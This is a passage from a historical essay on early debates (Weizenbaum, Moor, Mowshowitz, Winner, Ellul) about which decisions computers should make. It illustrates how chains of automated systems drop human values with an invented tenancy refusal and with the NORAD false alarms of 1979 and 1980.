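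Lederberg thought that much of the book was only an assertion of personal faith, and he called its view of the brain obscurantist. But he was persuaded that compassion and judgement need the "life-long experience of having been human", and he thought it both unlikely and undesirable that anyone would offer this experience to a machine. He added that we should require the same of the people we trust for ethical guidance. This is a considerable concession from a builder of DENDRAL, though he gave no more argument for the point than Weizenbaum had.

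Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed most sharply about psychotherapy. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders but harms the patient, and that therapy by machine would teach patients to regard themselves as objects. McCarthy answered that lobotomy isn't a cure if it destroys part of the personality, and he proposed applying medicine's usual tests for efficacy and side effects. Weizenbaum's fear is partly a prediction about patients, so such tests could in principle bear on it, but neither man had any results. McCarthy considered work on a computer psychotherapist premature and knew of no program he would support.

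Weizenbaum damaged his case by sometimes refusing to argue it. In his book he called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student was to know whether his research was obscene. Weizenbaum urged scientists to say no when an inner voice told them that something was wrong. Buchanan replied that hearing that someone has consulted his conscience is no great comfort, since nobody else knows what it tells him. This objection is serious because a society that is to keep some decisions from computers needs a way to identify them that its members can use without knowing what Weizenbaum's conscience tells him.

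### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum came closest to a general principle when he distinguished deciding from choosing. He wrote that instrumental reason, which works out how to reach an end that somebody has already set, can make decisions, but that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book describes deciding as a computation that people can ultimately program, and choosing as a product of judgement.

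A judge may reach the same four-year sentence by deciding or by choosing. She decides if she looks up the offence and the number of earlier convictions in a table and reads off the sentence. She chooses if she asks whether this man ought to go to prison at all and takes responsibility for her conclusion.

On this account, people can stop choosing even without computers. In the introduction that Computers and People reprinted, Weizenbaum quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on the men who made policy in the Pentagon. She wrote that they prided themselves on being rational, and that they "did not judge; they calculated". The book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, describes a change in people that he thought had started long before electronic computers. The distinction also connects his two arguments, because an official who accepts the output of a program he cannot explain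 may sign many decisions while choosing very little.

The distinction between choice and calculation is less useful for sorting cases. Almost any decision involves some of each, and an observer who sees only a four-year sentence cannot tell how the judge arrived at it. Sarasin (2022), who reread the book more than forty years after it first appeared in German, found it sweeping and contradictory. Weizenbaum certainly left his readers to work out much of how to apply the distinction.

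### Moor asks for evidence

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed tests that other people could apply. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) began by arguing that computers make decisions in a fuller sense than a coin does. Samuel's checkers program compares its options before it moves. The program isn't conscious of doing so, but a driver in heavy traffic can also make complicated decisions while thinking about something else. People use computers for their own purposes, but Americans also use a president to make decisions, and he still makes them. Moor separated the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, which others have to grant. People who grant this power to a computer give it control over part of their lives, and he thought they would be more likely to notice this if they admitted that the computer was deciding.

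Moor treated how well a computer makes a given kind of decision as an empirical question, and for most kinds nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. Newell and Simon expected machines to match the range of the human mind in the visible future, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought significant further progress extremely unlikely. Moor held that neither side had the evidence for its prediction. DENDRAL performed at an expert level even compared with the best chemists, but only on certain families of molecules, and in most of chemistry computers performed like novices or worse.

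The evidence that counts depends on whether the standards for a decision are clear or fuzzy. When they are clear, one can classify every decision as right or wrong. Somebody who bets on horses either picks winners or doesn't, and if he keeps picking them it hardly matters that he can't say how. When the standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, there may be no way to count the correct decisions, so one has to examine the reasons. Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, on which Buchanan had also worked. It advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, often before anybody had identified the bacteria for certain. It had more than 200 rules, each with conditions and a conclusion, and could show a doctor why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable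 in 75 per cent of cases. But the experts disagreed among themselves about some therapies, and Moor did not report how often they would have accepted one another's recommendations.

Moor applied these tests to Weizenbaum's judge and psychiatrist. He took Weizenbaum to be saying that computers are outsiders to human affairs and must therefore decide on inappropriate bases. Moor replied that a well-informed outsider can be competent. A visiting physician may treat the sick better than anyone in the community he visits, and a computer may be good at choosing drugs for an infection even though it never has one. Moor also complained that Weizenbaum had not said what he meant by "bases". If he meant the machine's internal workings, people seldom inspect these in one another before trusting a decision. If he meant the reasons a computer could give, a computer might conceivably support a verdict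 with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor allowed that this might never happen, but denied that it was impossible.

Moor was equally critical of people who accept a decision because "the computer says so". A company might announce that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff when the computer has only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Moor wanted people to ask each time exactly what the computer is competent to do and what evidence there is of that competence. He thought these questions were especially important where computers help to decide whether to launch missiles.

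Competence does not settle which decisions people ought to hand over, so Moor then examined some general rules. One would keep computers from making any decision that people want to make themselves. This seems sensible for choosing which shoe to put on first, but if a computer's diagnoses would save many lives, the lives matter more than the pleasure of deciding. A second rule would reserve every decision that people make more competently. Moor thought it might be right to give up some competence to spare people very boring or dangerous work, such as some factory jobs and long space flights. The last rule would forbid computers from making any decision that people cannot override. Wiener had wanted a handle in his automatic car, but Moor saw a persuasive argument for removing it if computers drove far more safely than people and accidents soared whenever someone took over.

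Moor replaced all these rules with a single test, which was whether a computer or a person would better serve our goals and values in each situation. Because the test relies on those goals and values, he held that computers should never decide what the basic ones are or which of them come first. His examples included promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. People judge every other decision by these basic goals and, by definition, have no further goals by which to judge them. Moor didn't expect the ban to restrict computers very much, because people rarely change their basic goals.

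### If the machine does better

Moor directed his reply at the moral argument. He did not refute the practical one, and his own tests give it some support. He would accept a program nobody understands if it had a good enough record under clear standards, as he would accept the man who picks winning horses. But most policy questions have fuzzy standards, so the program has to supply reasons, and an incomprehensible program cannot give reasons that anybody can check. Moor also warned that economic pressure would tempt people not to ask about a computer's competence, much as Weizenbaum had warned that officials would come to depend on programs they could not question.

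Moor's reply to the moral argument partly succeeded. Weizenbaum had written that a computer's grounds for a decision must "always and necessarily" be unacceptable, but he had not proved so strong a claim. His argument is weak for a decision like choosing an antibiotic if the computer chooses better than a doctor. A patient is unlikely to prefer a less effective drug just because the doctor who chose it has also been ill.

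Some tasks are different because part of what people want is for a human being to do them. A machine may compose a better apology than the person who owes it, but the injured party wants the apology to come from that person. Weizenbaum thought of therapy this way, since he believed that one person helps another by sharing the experience of the other's troubles. Similarly, a judge has to answer for the sentence she passes. Moor agreed that computers are causally but not legally or morally responsible for their decisions, and that people therefore have a continuing responsibility for using them. A computer might draft outstanding reasons for sending a man to prison, but somebody would still have to adopt those reasons as their own.

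Moor's comparison can account for all of this. If people value being judged or comforted by a person, that counts against the computer, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Weizenbaum would have rejected this trade-off because he wanted a prohibition. An absolute prohibition is hard to defend in Colby's understaffed hospitals, where the alternative to a machine might be no therapist at all, unless machine therapy harms patients or human culture as Weizenbaum predicted.

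But Moor's exception probably covers more than he supposed. It keeps for people any decision about which basic values come first, and people make such decisions far more often than they revise their ideals. When a judge weighs a prisoner's suffering against the safety of strangers in a case that no guideline covers, the judge is ranking two of the values on Moor's list, if only for one defendant. Moor could answer that people should fix the ranking in advance and let the computer apply it, but this would work only for the cases they had thought of.

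## How could a chain of machines leave out human values?

Moor's test compares how well a person and a computer would make a single decision. The test is harder to apply when several computers share a decision, because each computer's part may seem too small to count as a decision. One program records a missed payment, another adds up points, and a third compares the total with a cutoff. Few people would insist that a human do any of these tasks. Some critics in the 1960s and 1970s nevertheless thought that human values could be lost along such a chain.

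Their argument has no single founding text, so readers have to piece it together from works mostly about other subjects. Michael (1962) wrote mainly about jobs and leisure in *Cybernation*, a report to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California. Mowshowitz (1977), a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, attacked bureaucracy in a public lecture, *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, a work of political theory, asked whether technology had escaped political control. The French social critic Jacques Ellul had been asking a similar question since the 1950s, and in *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980) he argued that separate technologies had joined into one system. Between them, these writers describe four ways a chain of machines could leave out human values.

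### A refused tenancy

In this invented case, a man owes money to a furniture shop and, like the woman who asked her bank for a loan, misses three payments because he is in hospital. His sister telephones the shop to explain, and a clerk tells her not to worry. When he comes home he pays everything he owes, and a year later he applies to rent a flat.

His application depends on four computers. The shop's billing computer has recorded three missed payments, and a credit bureau's computer has copied that record into his file. A scoring program uses the file to calculate a score of 540. The letting agency's computer rejects anybody who scores below 600, so it prints a refusal letter, and somebody at the agency posts it.

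All four computers worked properly. He did miss the payments, the bureau copied the record correctly, the scoring program added up the score correctly, and 540 is less than 600. But anyone who knew about the hospital would probably have let him have the flat.

### What the record has no space for

One machine can pass to the next only what somebody has coded. The clerk knew about the hospital, but the billing record has fields only for an account number, an amount, a due date and whether the money arrived. The bureau therefore learns that the customer missed three payments, and the letting agency sees only his score of 540.

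Suppose a second customer has the same record, but missed his three payments because he had spent the money at the races. The bureau holds identical files on the two men, so any program that works from those files has to treat them alike, however good it is. A lower cutoff would let in both, and a better scoring method would raise or lower both scores equally. No improvement to the last three machines in this chain would help the man who was ill, because the reason he missed his payments was left out before they started. Burck had thought the worry about computers would become academic if they grew good enough, but that would not happen here.

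Mowshowitz made this point about large organisations in general. He argued that their record formats exclude some observations, which limits both the problems managers notice and the solutions they consider. Whoever decides what counts as evidence, and how to reason from it, also largely decides the conclusions. His example was Edward Peeples, a medical sociologist who had collected anecdotes suggesting that thousands of poor Americans relied on pet food for much of their diet. Peeples refused to conduct a national survey because he thought hardly anybody would volunteer something so humiliating. Anecdotes cannot establish a figure like "thousands", and people who ask for better evidence are not always trying to ignore the poor. But Peeples was probably right about the survey, and a planning program that relied on one would have treated the problem as almost nonexistent.

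Michael thought the loss would spread from the records to the people who used them. If planners attended mainly to the parts of a problem that a computer could process, they would come to care most about values that suited this way of working. He believed this had already happened in civil defence, where planners had studied the aspects of survival after a nuclear attack that computers could handle and neglected the psychological and social breakdown that would follow. He feared that the idea of the individual might eventually be "swallowed up in statistics". Ellul described a similar process in industry, which first broke work into very simple pieces and then combined them into new wholes that people did not find satisfying. The score of 540 is also such a whole, a picture of a man assembled from a few simple facts about him.

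### Nobody to ask

The tenancy chain also has no step where anyone asks a person a question. A letting agent with a paper file might have rung the man and asked what went wrong that winter. The agency could add such a step even with computers, but organisations usually link their machines to avoid needing one.

Michael described a large shoe distributor that planned to attach a punched card to every box. When a shop sold a pair, the card would go back to a central office to guide reordering and sales analysis. He noted that engineers were automating the collection of data for computers and finding quicker ways to carry out what the computers produced. Once they have done both, one machine's output can go straight into another. This is plainly an improvement for shoes. But Michael also listed managers' reasons for wanting fewer employees, including long coffee breaks, union negotiations and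 human error. Replacing employees to avoid these problems also removes people who could stop the work to question it.

Factories changed in a similar way. Ellul borrowed a comparison between old and new factories from the French writer Georges Seurat. In an old factory, separate workshops kept stocks of material between them, so trouble in one did not spread to the rest. In a new one, a single large machine performs each stage, and material flows continuously between stages without stocks. Information has to flow automatically too, so the factory needs computers. A stock of parts gives people time to notice a bad batch before the next workshop uses it. A tray of files on a clerk's desk does the same for paperwork, though that isn't its purpose.

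Ellul thought that such a factory would still need people. *The Technological System* insists that the whole operation depends on someone well trained, attentive and aware of his responsibility, who will not strike or commit sabotage, because the damage would be immense. This counts against the idea that linked machines run without human beings, but the person in the control room is there to keep the material flowing. The letting agency probably also has someone who makes sure that the computer prints its letters every night, but he plays no part in deciding the man's application.

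Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology, thought that powerful systems had always tended to get rid of people who might object. In a 1964 article that Hong summarises, he argued that automation had finally removed authoritarian technology's greatest weakness, its dependence on "resistant and sometimes actively disobedient" human beings. Unlike a billing program, a clerk who thinks a rule is cruel can bend it or deliberately lose the form. Mumford wanted to cut such systems back until people could intervene in them and turn them to other purposes. He admired the astronaut John Glenn, who insisted on flying his spacecraft by hand when its automatic control began to malfunction, with the message "Let man take over!" Glenn, however, was on board, had trained for the job and knew that something was wrong, whereas at the letting agency nothing has gone wrong that an operator would notice.

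### Answering for one link

If the man complains, the shop can tell him that he missed the payments. The bureau can say that it copied what the shop sent. The designer of the score can say that people with such records fall behind more often on average, and the letting agency can say that it applies the same cutoff to everybody. Each answer may be true, but none of them is about whether he should have the flat.

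Winner explained that this happens in large technical systems because hardly anybody has access to the whole sequence people commonly imagine, in which somebody chooses an end, picks a tool, uses it and judges the result. Most people enter at a single point, usually at the end, as consumers. Winner called this "utilization" rather than use, because consumers have no part in setting the system's goals or choosing among designs. The letting agency is in this position when it uses the score, even though it seems to the applicant to be in charge.

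Mowshowitz distinguished technical from moral responsibility. When managers divide a decision among specialists, they spread responsibility for getting each part technically right through the organisation, but not moral responsibility. The specialist can hardly see how his work contributes to the organisation's effect on society, and a program may eventually take over his technical responsibility too. Responsibility is then "everywhere and nowhere". Michael expected something like this in Congress. If computers encouraged the government to plan over longer periods, members would vote for programmes that outlasted their terms, and some of their responsibility would pass to the machines that had produced the plans.

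This way of losing values is easier to repair than the first, because the law can decide who is responsible. If a court held the letting agency liable for the whole refusal, the agency would have a good reason to trace the 540 back to the three missed payments and ask the man about them. That would use up some of the time and money the chain was supposed to save, which is presumably why nobody does it voluntarily.

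### Making the next system fit

People also redesign later systems to suit earlier ones, and may eventually adjust their own aims too. For example, Michael wrote that the building trade would probably automate by redesigning buildings so that nobody had to lay bricks, which would be easier than inventing a mechanical bricklayer. The electronics industry had automated this way, mostly by replacing wires with printed circuits that needed no wiring. This is good engineering, and there is nothing wrong with giving up the old methods.

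It is more troubling when people redesign an application form. Suppose the letting agency's old form asked, "Is there anything else we should know?" The scoring program can't read the answers, so the agency drops the question, and then it has no work for the employee who used to read them. After a few years landlords start asking for "tenants over 600", although they originally wanted tenants who would pay the rent and look after the flat. Applicants adapt too. A careful woman who has never borrowed anything takes out a credit card just to get a score.

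Winner called this "reverse adaptation", which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His example was the fashion for speed-reading courses, which treat reading as taking in as much information as possible per minute, so that stopping to think about a sentence counts as reading badly. Mars Hill Audio's *Book excerpt* recalls that the sociologist Robert Merton had described the same reversal, writing that technique turns ends into means and means into ends. According to Hong, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm deplored a society whose ideal man was a kind of alienated automaton.

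The idea was evidently current among planners and students of systems. *The New Utopians* (Boguslaw, 1965) dealt with system design and social change. Hasan Ozbekhan gave his planning paper *The triumph of technology* (1967) the subtitle "'can' implies 'ought'". The phrase reverses a familiar principle of moral philosophy, that people can have a duty to do only what they are able to do, and makes being able to do something the reason for doing it.

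Mowshowitz thought that welfare offices were already fitting their goals to what computers did well. Computers are good at keeping track of transactions, so officials who had set out to reform welfare concentrated on catching fraud and standardising reports. He cited Ida Hoos's study of a 1960s attempt to apply systems analysis to welfare in California. On his account, the designers had decided what information they needed by looking at what computers could do, and had paid too little attention to what welfare was for. He predicted that computers would turn the caseworker into a "data gathering policeman". He also admitted that a well-designed system might cut the cost of paperwork and give clients a better chance of receiving the benefits they were entitled to. That is a large concession, since a family short of money may well prefer its full benefit to a sympathetic caseworker. Mowshowitz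 still thought the long-term effects would be harmful, but wrote that the effects on social workers could only be guessed at.

Reverse adaptation is also hard to undo. Michael pointed out that by the time people notice the harm, the equipment will be in place. A firm that wants to go back has to pay to remove it and rebuild the old system, without knowing whether its competitors will do the same. The letting agency would have to restore the question to its form, hire someone to read the answers, and persuade its landlords that a tenant with a score of 540 may be perfectly good.

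### Four links at 95 per cent

Real chains make mistakes as well, and mistakes accumulate. Suppose each of the four links handles 95 applicants in 100 correctly, and that a mistake at one link makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all four handle an applicant correctly is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

About 19 applicants in 100 therefore suffer at least one mistake, even though every operator can honestly report an error rate of 5 per cent. With ten links, only about 60 applicants in 100 would avoid a mistake. For a four-link chain to handle 95 per cent of applicants without a mistake, each link would have to be right about 98.7 per cent of the time.

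But mistakes are often not independent. If every link goes wrong for the same five applicants in 100, perhaps because they share their names with other people, all four links are right for the other 95. If no applicant suffers more than one mistake, 20 people suffer one each, and all four links are right for only 80. The true figure must lie between 80 and 95 per cent, so the independent case is close to the worst. Overlapping mistakes harm fewer people but harm them repeatedly, and applicants with common names will probably have the same trouble at the next agency.

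More than 81 per cent of applicants may get the right letter, because some mistakes, such as a scoring program printing 700 instead of 720, make no difference to the result, and two mistakes can cancel out. Putting a clerk after each link may help. If the clerks caught and corrected half of the mistakes, each link would be right 97.5 per cent of the time and all four about 90 per cent of the time. But clerks also make copying errors. If they introduced errors into 3 per cent of the correct records, all four links would be right only about 80 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with no clerks.

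Accuracy is a separate problem from the loss of values. Even if every link were right every time, the chain would still refuse the man who had been in hospital.

### Old values or none?

The critics' conclusion could be the strong claim that a chain of machines contains no human values, or the weaker claim that it contains values its designers fixed earlier and nobody can revise for the case at hand.

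Some of the rhetoric of the period sounds like the strong claim. Ellul wrote about what he called technique, which he defined, as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Society*, as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every human activity. Critics have questioned whether any such totality exists. Ellul also wrote, as quoted by Hong, that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy". But Winner, who knew this literature well, denied that anyone had ever claimed that technical means were totally cut off from human wants. He pointed out that even Ellul thought the technological society rested on middle-class ideals such as profit, comfort and convenience, and that technique could advance only by satisfying social needs. Ellul's complaint was that people had stopped examining those ideals.

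The strong claim is false of the tenancy chain. Somebody set the cutoff at 600 because they thought landlords getting their rent mattered more than housing people who might not pay. Setting it at 500 would have given more weight to housing them. Samuel said that a machine's intentions come from its programmer. It is hard to see how people could build a chain of machines without putting some of their preferences into it.

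The weak claim fits the example much better, but whether its second half holds depends on how people set up the system. The shop could add a code for illness to its billing records, and the scoring program could ignore any payment with that code. The man would then get his flat. The next applicant might have missed his payments because he was paying for his brother's funeral, and there would be no code for that. Designers can keep adding codes as long as they hear about such cases, but each code comes too late for the person whose case prompted it. They may not hear about many, because Michael expected planners to become like the managers of large self-service institutions, who find an occasional complaint too much trouble to deal with individually.

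A chain also has a difficulty that a single program lacks, because its parts are designed for different purposes. The shop recorded missed payments to collect its debts, the bureau gathered such records to help lenders, and the letting agency used them to choose tenants. Each designer fixed some values for his own purpose, but nobody asked how much a stay in hospital should count against a person who needs somewhere to live. Weizenbaum complained about programs that had no authors, but even if every program in this chain has an author who can explain it, the policy they produce together has no author.

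Machines may not be to blame for this. Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, called bureaus, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood", and thought that they too would give the right answers only to people who asked the right questions. Four clerks with four rulebooks might have refused the man too. Mowshowitz recalled the Pentagon's reports from Vietnam, in which, he said, air strikes had destroyed more bridges than the region could have contained, and the number of Viet Cong killed exceeded the total population. He took this as a sign of what happens when information is passed up a hierarchy by formal procedures. People handled those reports, so having people involved is no protection if their job is only to pass things on. Mowshowitz therefore treated the computer as one factor among several and put most of the blame on bureaucracy. Computers do make one difference, as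 Mumford noticed, because a clerk can depart from his rulebook, and occasionally does, while a program can depart from its rules only if somebody has written another rule to allow it.

Winner discussed the political scientist Charles Lindblom's more optimistic view. Lindblom argued that no government agency can consider every value, and that none needs to if each value one agency neglects is a major concern of another. Every important value then has its "watchdog". On this view, the letting agency need not consider illness if a hospital social worker or a tenants' association does. Lindblom admitted that some interests lack a strong enough watchdog. Winner went further and asked what guarantees that so many partial efforts will add up to something good. He compared Lindblom's view to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and doubted that it would still hold once systems became complex enough or changed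 fast enough.

The tenancy case suggests a further doubt, because a watchdog has to know that something is wrong before it can act. The man's letter does not mention furniture. A banking regulator could inspect the bureau and a housing officer could inspect the agency, and both could find everything in order.

### The letting agent's prejudices

A clerk who can bend a rule out of mercy can also bend it out of spite. The letting agent who phones the man will hear his accent, and may believe the story about the hospital from an applicant he likes but call it an excuse from someone of another race. Written rules can protect people from this, because a record with no space for race or religion cannot pass either on directly, just as it could not pass on the hospital stay. In a segregated town, though, an address may still reveal a lot about an applicant's race or religion.

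Buchanan had made a similar point against Weizenbaum, observing that voters want officials to treat them as anonymous. An applicant who expects hostility may welcome the indifference that Michael feared planners would develop toward individuals. A written rule is also easier to dispute than an agent's private impression, because the man can ask what the cutoff is and compare it with his own score. The benefits that Mowshowitz thought computers might deliver could come partly from this, if some clients had been going without because a caseworker disapproved of them.

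Equal treatment is also a human value, so a chain may protect one value while losing another. The weak claim still holds, because the people who wrote the rules chose the value beforehand and nobody can revise it for a particular applicant. But this isn't purely a loss, since people sometimes want a decision that nobody can revise. Whether they should want one for tenancies depends on whether rules ignore relevant facts more often than human letting agents act on irrelevant ones.

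The protection also depends on what is in the rules. Suppose a town has ten letting agencies, and the agents at three of them will not accept tenants of the man's race. He can still rent from the other seven. If all ten buy the same score and it is fair, he can rent from any of them. But if its designer has deducted points for living in the district where most people of his race live, all ten may refuse him. That score would be hard to replace, because by the time anybody noticed the problem, the agencies would have rewritten their forms and dismissed their clerks to suit it.

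## What evidence did the early critics have?

The refused tenant and Wiener's bottle factory are both invented cases. Such cases can show how a machine might leave out something that matters, but not that any machine has done so. Burck complained in 1964 that the warnings about computers rested on supposition. By 1980 the critics could also point to real cases from the Vietnam War, nuclear warning systems, welfare and banking, though the evidence for these is very uneven. It is best for the nuclear false alarms, where people caught the machines' mistakes, and worst for the war, where the critics feared that nobody had caught them.

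### Vietnam and Cambodia

Weizenbaum's 1972 article mentions the target selection systems of the Vietnam War but does not name any system, describe a target it selected, or cite a source. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the programs were patchworks, or how carefully officers reviewed the target lists before ordering airstrikes. The accident with the weather balloons has a source, a 1971 item in *Science*, but it involved no weapons.

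Weizenbaum argued that a similar error in a military system could launch a fleet of nuclear missiles, and that "only censorship" kept people from knowing how many such accidents had already happened with other weapons. Armed forces do keep some mistakes secret, but if secrecy explains why he had no cases, his readers couldn't tell whether there had been hundreds of accidents or none. He also compared officials who rely on computers to a bomber pilot who doesn't feel responsible for burned children because he never sees their village. A pilot is just as far from the village without a computer, and Weizenbaum offered no evidence about what the officials felt.

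His book also discusses the falsified records of the American bombing of Cambodia. This case is different because somebody has to decide to falsify a record, and the people who did so were plainly responsible. A computer that adds up bombing reports will include the false ones, and an official who reads the totals cannot tell. The case therefore supports the argument that a chain of machines passes on only what somebody has put into it. It gives little support to the argument about programs nobody understands, since the people who falsified the records must have understood the reporting system well enough to deceive others with it.

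Mowshowitz's story about the Pentagon's impossible bridge counts has a sourcing problem as well. He attributed it only to "many observers" of the time.

### The moon over Greenland

Nuclear false alarms are much better documented, partly because Congress investigated them and partly because the government has since declassified many of the documents. The earliest well-known case is from October 1960. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of such documents with commentary, a new early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. People quickly realised the report was false.

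The radar had correctly detected a real object, the moon. Presumably nobody had thought of the moon when they decided what the system should treat as a missile. This fits Neisser's point that a computer can deal only with the circumstances its programmer anticipated. Wiener could not have used the case in his article, which had come out earlier the same year.

By the late 1970s the American missile warning system was a long chain of machines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how it worked. Satellites watched for the heat of a missile's engine and radars tracked the missile itself, so a real attack should show up in two physically different ways. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to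 three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts.

When something looked suspicious, officers at the four posts conferred. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 to assess possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to the next level of conference, which brought in more senior officials such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two of these alarms came from real objects, a falling rocket body and some Soviet missiles fired in training. The other two came from false attack data in the computers. Nobody had ever called a conference at the highest level, which would have included the President.

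### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, test software on NORAD's computers simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated missiles appeared on the live warning display. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). He wrote that the system "properly and automatically" sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The machines that passed on the warning did what their designers intended, as did the last three computers in the tenancy case.

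NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such anomalies within sixty seconds, because they could see data that had not passed through NORAD. A conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. By then people had begun to act on the alarm. The National Security Archive reports that ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post for nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that nobody had put the nuclear forces on a higher alert.

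Accounts of that day conflict. According to another National Security Archive posting, eight minutes after NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, it concluded that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, writes in his memoirs that Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told by telephone at three in the morning that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. By this account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when he heard in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the figure of 2,200 doesn't match the others.

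Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive calls this a distortion, because the test software had reached the live display in a way nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". This is better evidence for Weizenbaum's argument about incomprehensible programs than anything he cited in 1972, because the people in charge of one of the world's most important computer systems could not work out exactly what it had done, even with plenty of time to study it.

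### A 46-cent chip

The fault of June 1980 was simpler. NORAD continually tested its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the machine that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so a message that should have reported 000 missiles might report 002 or 200. NORAD's officers had no display of what the machine was sending.

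At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required it on any indication of an attack. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

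According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the missiles appeared in no order that made sense for an attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Someone who knows what an attack should look like can make these comparisons without being warned about faulty chips.

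The officers' own procedures also continued after they were no longer needed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference mainly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level normally set off other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced it, and SAC again sent its crews out to start their engines.

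NORAD then made several repairs that its engineers could easily have made earlier if they had thought of the problem. They changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, added programs to check the accuracy of outgoing messages, and gave NORAD a display of what it was sending. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer was now told to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data before alerting the crews. Wiener had expected much the same of failsafe devices.

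### Did people or luck prevent a war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because the machines had produced false information but "the human part correctly evaluated it". Brown had told Carter much the same about the November incident. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. GAO officials testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and that fixing the chip and the lax test procedures had eventually cost over $16 million.

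Both sides can use these alarms. The critics were right that linked machines would automatically pass on an absurd result and that people might act on it by rote. SAC's duty controller started the bombers' engines because of a few wrong digits, even though NORAD had told his command post that it saw nothing. In his defence, missiles from submarines could arrive very soon, bombers on the ground are easy to destroy, and starting an engine does not commit anyone to dropping a bomb. Defenders of the system could answer that it left the irreversible decisions to people, who made them correctly.

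Officers could override the computers because, unlike the officer at a SAGE console, they had information that didn't come from the faulty part of the chain. If the satellites had sent their data only to NORAD, the officers at SAC would have had only a telephone to check whether the missiles on their screens were real, and very little time to do it. Keeping a person in the system is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, and Wiener had thought the same of an off switch.

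The officers' perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. No real attack took place, so someone who called every alarm false without checking would have had the same record. Hart and Goldwater described an "air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the data, and asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first.

Nor do a few safe outcomes show that the risk was small. Suppose each of the four serious alarms had a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all four would still be

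0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

so an observer who saw four safe outcomes could not rule out a risk that everyone would consider intolerable. Nobody knows the true figure, and it may have been far lower. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, argued that it depended on circumstances. If an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, nervous officials might have launched the bombers. He thought that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals because they were reluctant to admit that the organisation had a problem. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote at the time that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

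Bruce Blair, another critic the Archive cites, thought the human safeguards were getting weaker. In the late 1970s war planners adopted an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way, and he believed this eroded the practice of first confirming that the attack was real. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. A few people in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles if the command had lost contact with the country's leaders, nuclear bombs were exploding and other specified conditions held. Perimeter was much closer than anything in the American system to the machine Wiener had worried about, although it did not learn and still needed people to act.

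Wiener and Weizenbaum had published their main arguments before November 1979, so they did not base their predictions on the alarms. The alarms later supported those predictions only partly, since the machines failed much as the critics had expected but the people did better than expected.

### Welfare in California

Ida Hoos, who wrote *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972), looked more closely than the other early critics at how civil servants used formal models. One of her cases was the California welfare project that Mowshowitz cited. As he retells her 1967 study, the analysts claimed to be objective but were ignorant of the problem. Their methods required a model, and to build one they made arbitrary decisions about what to assume, which data mattered, what the objectives were and how much each was worth.

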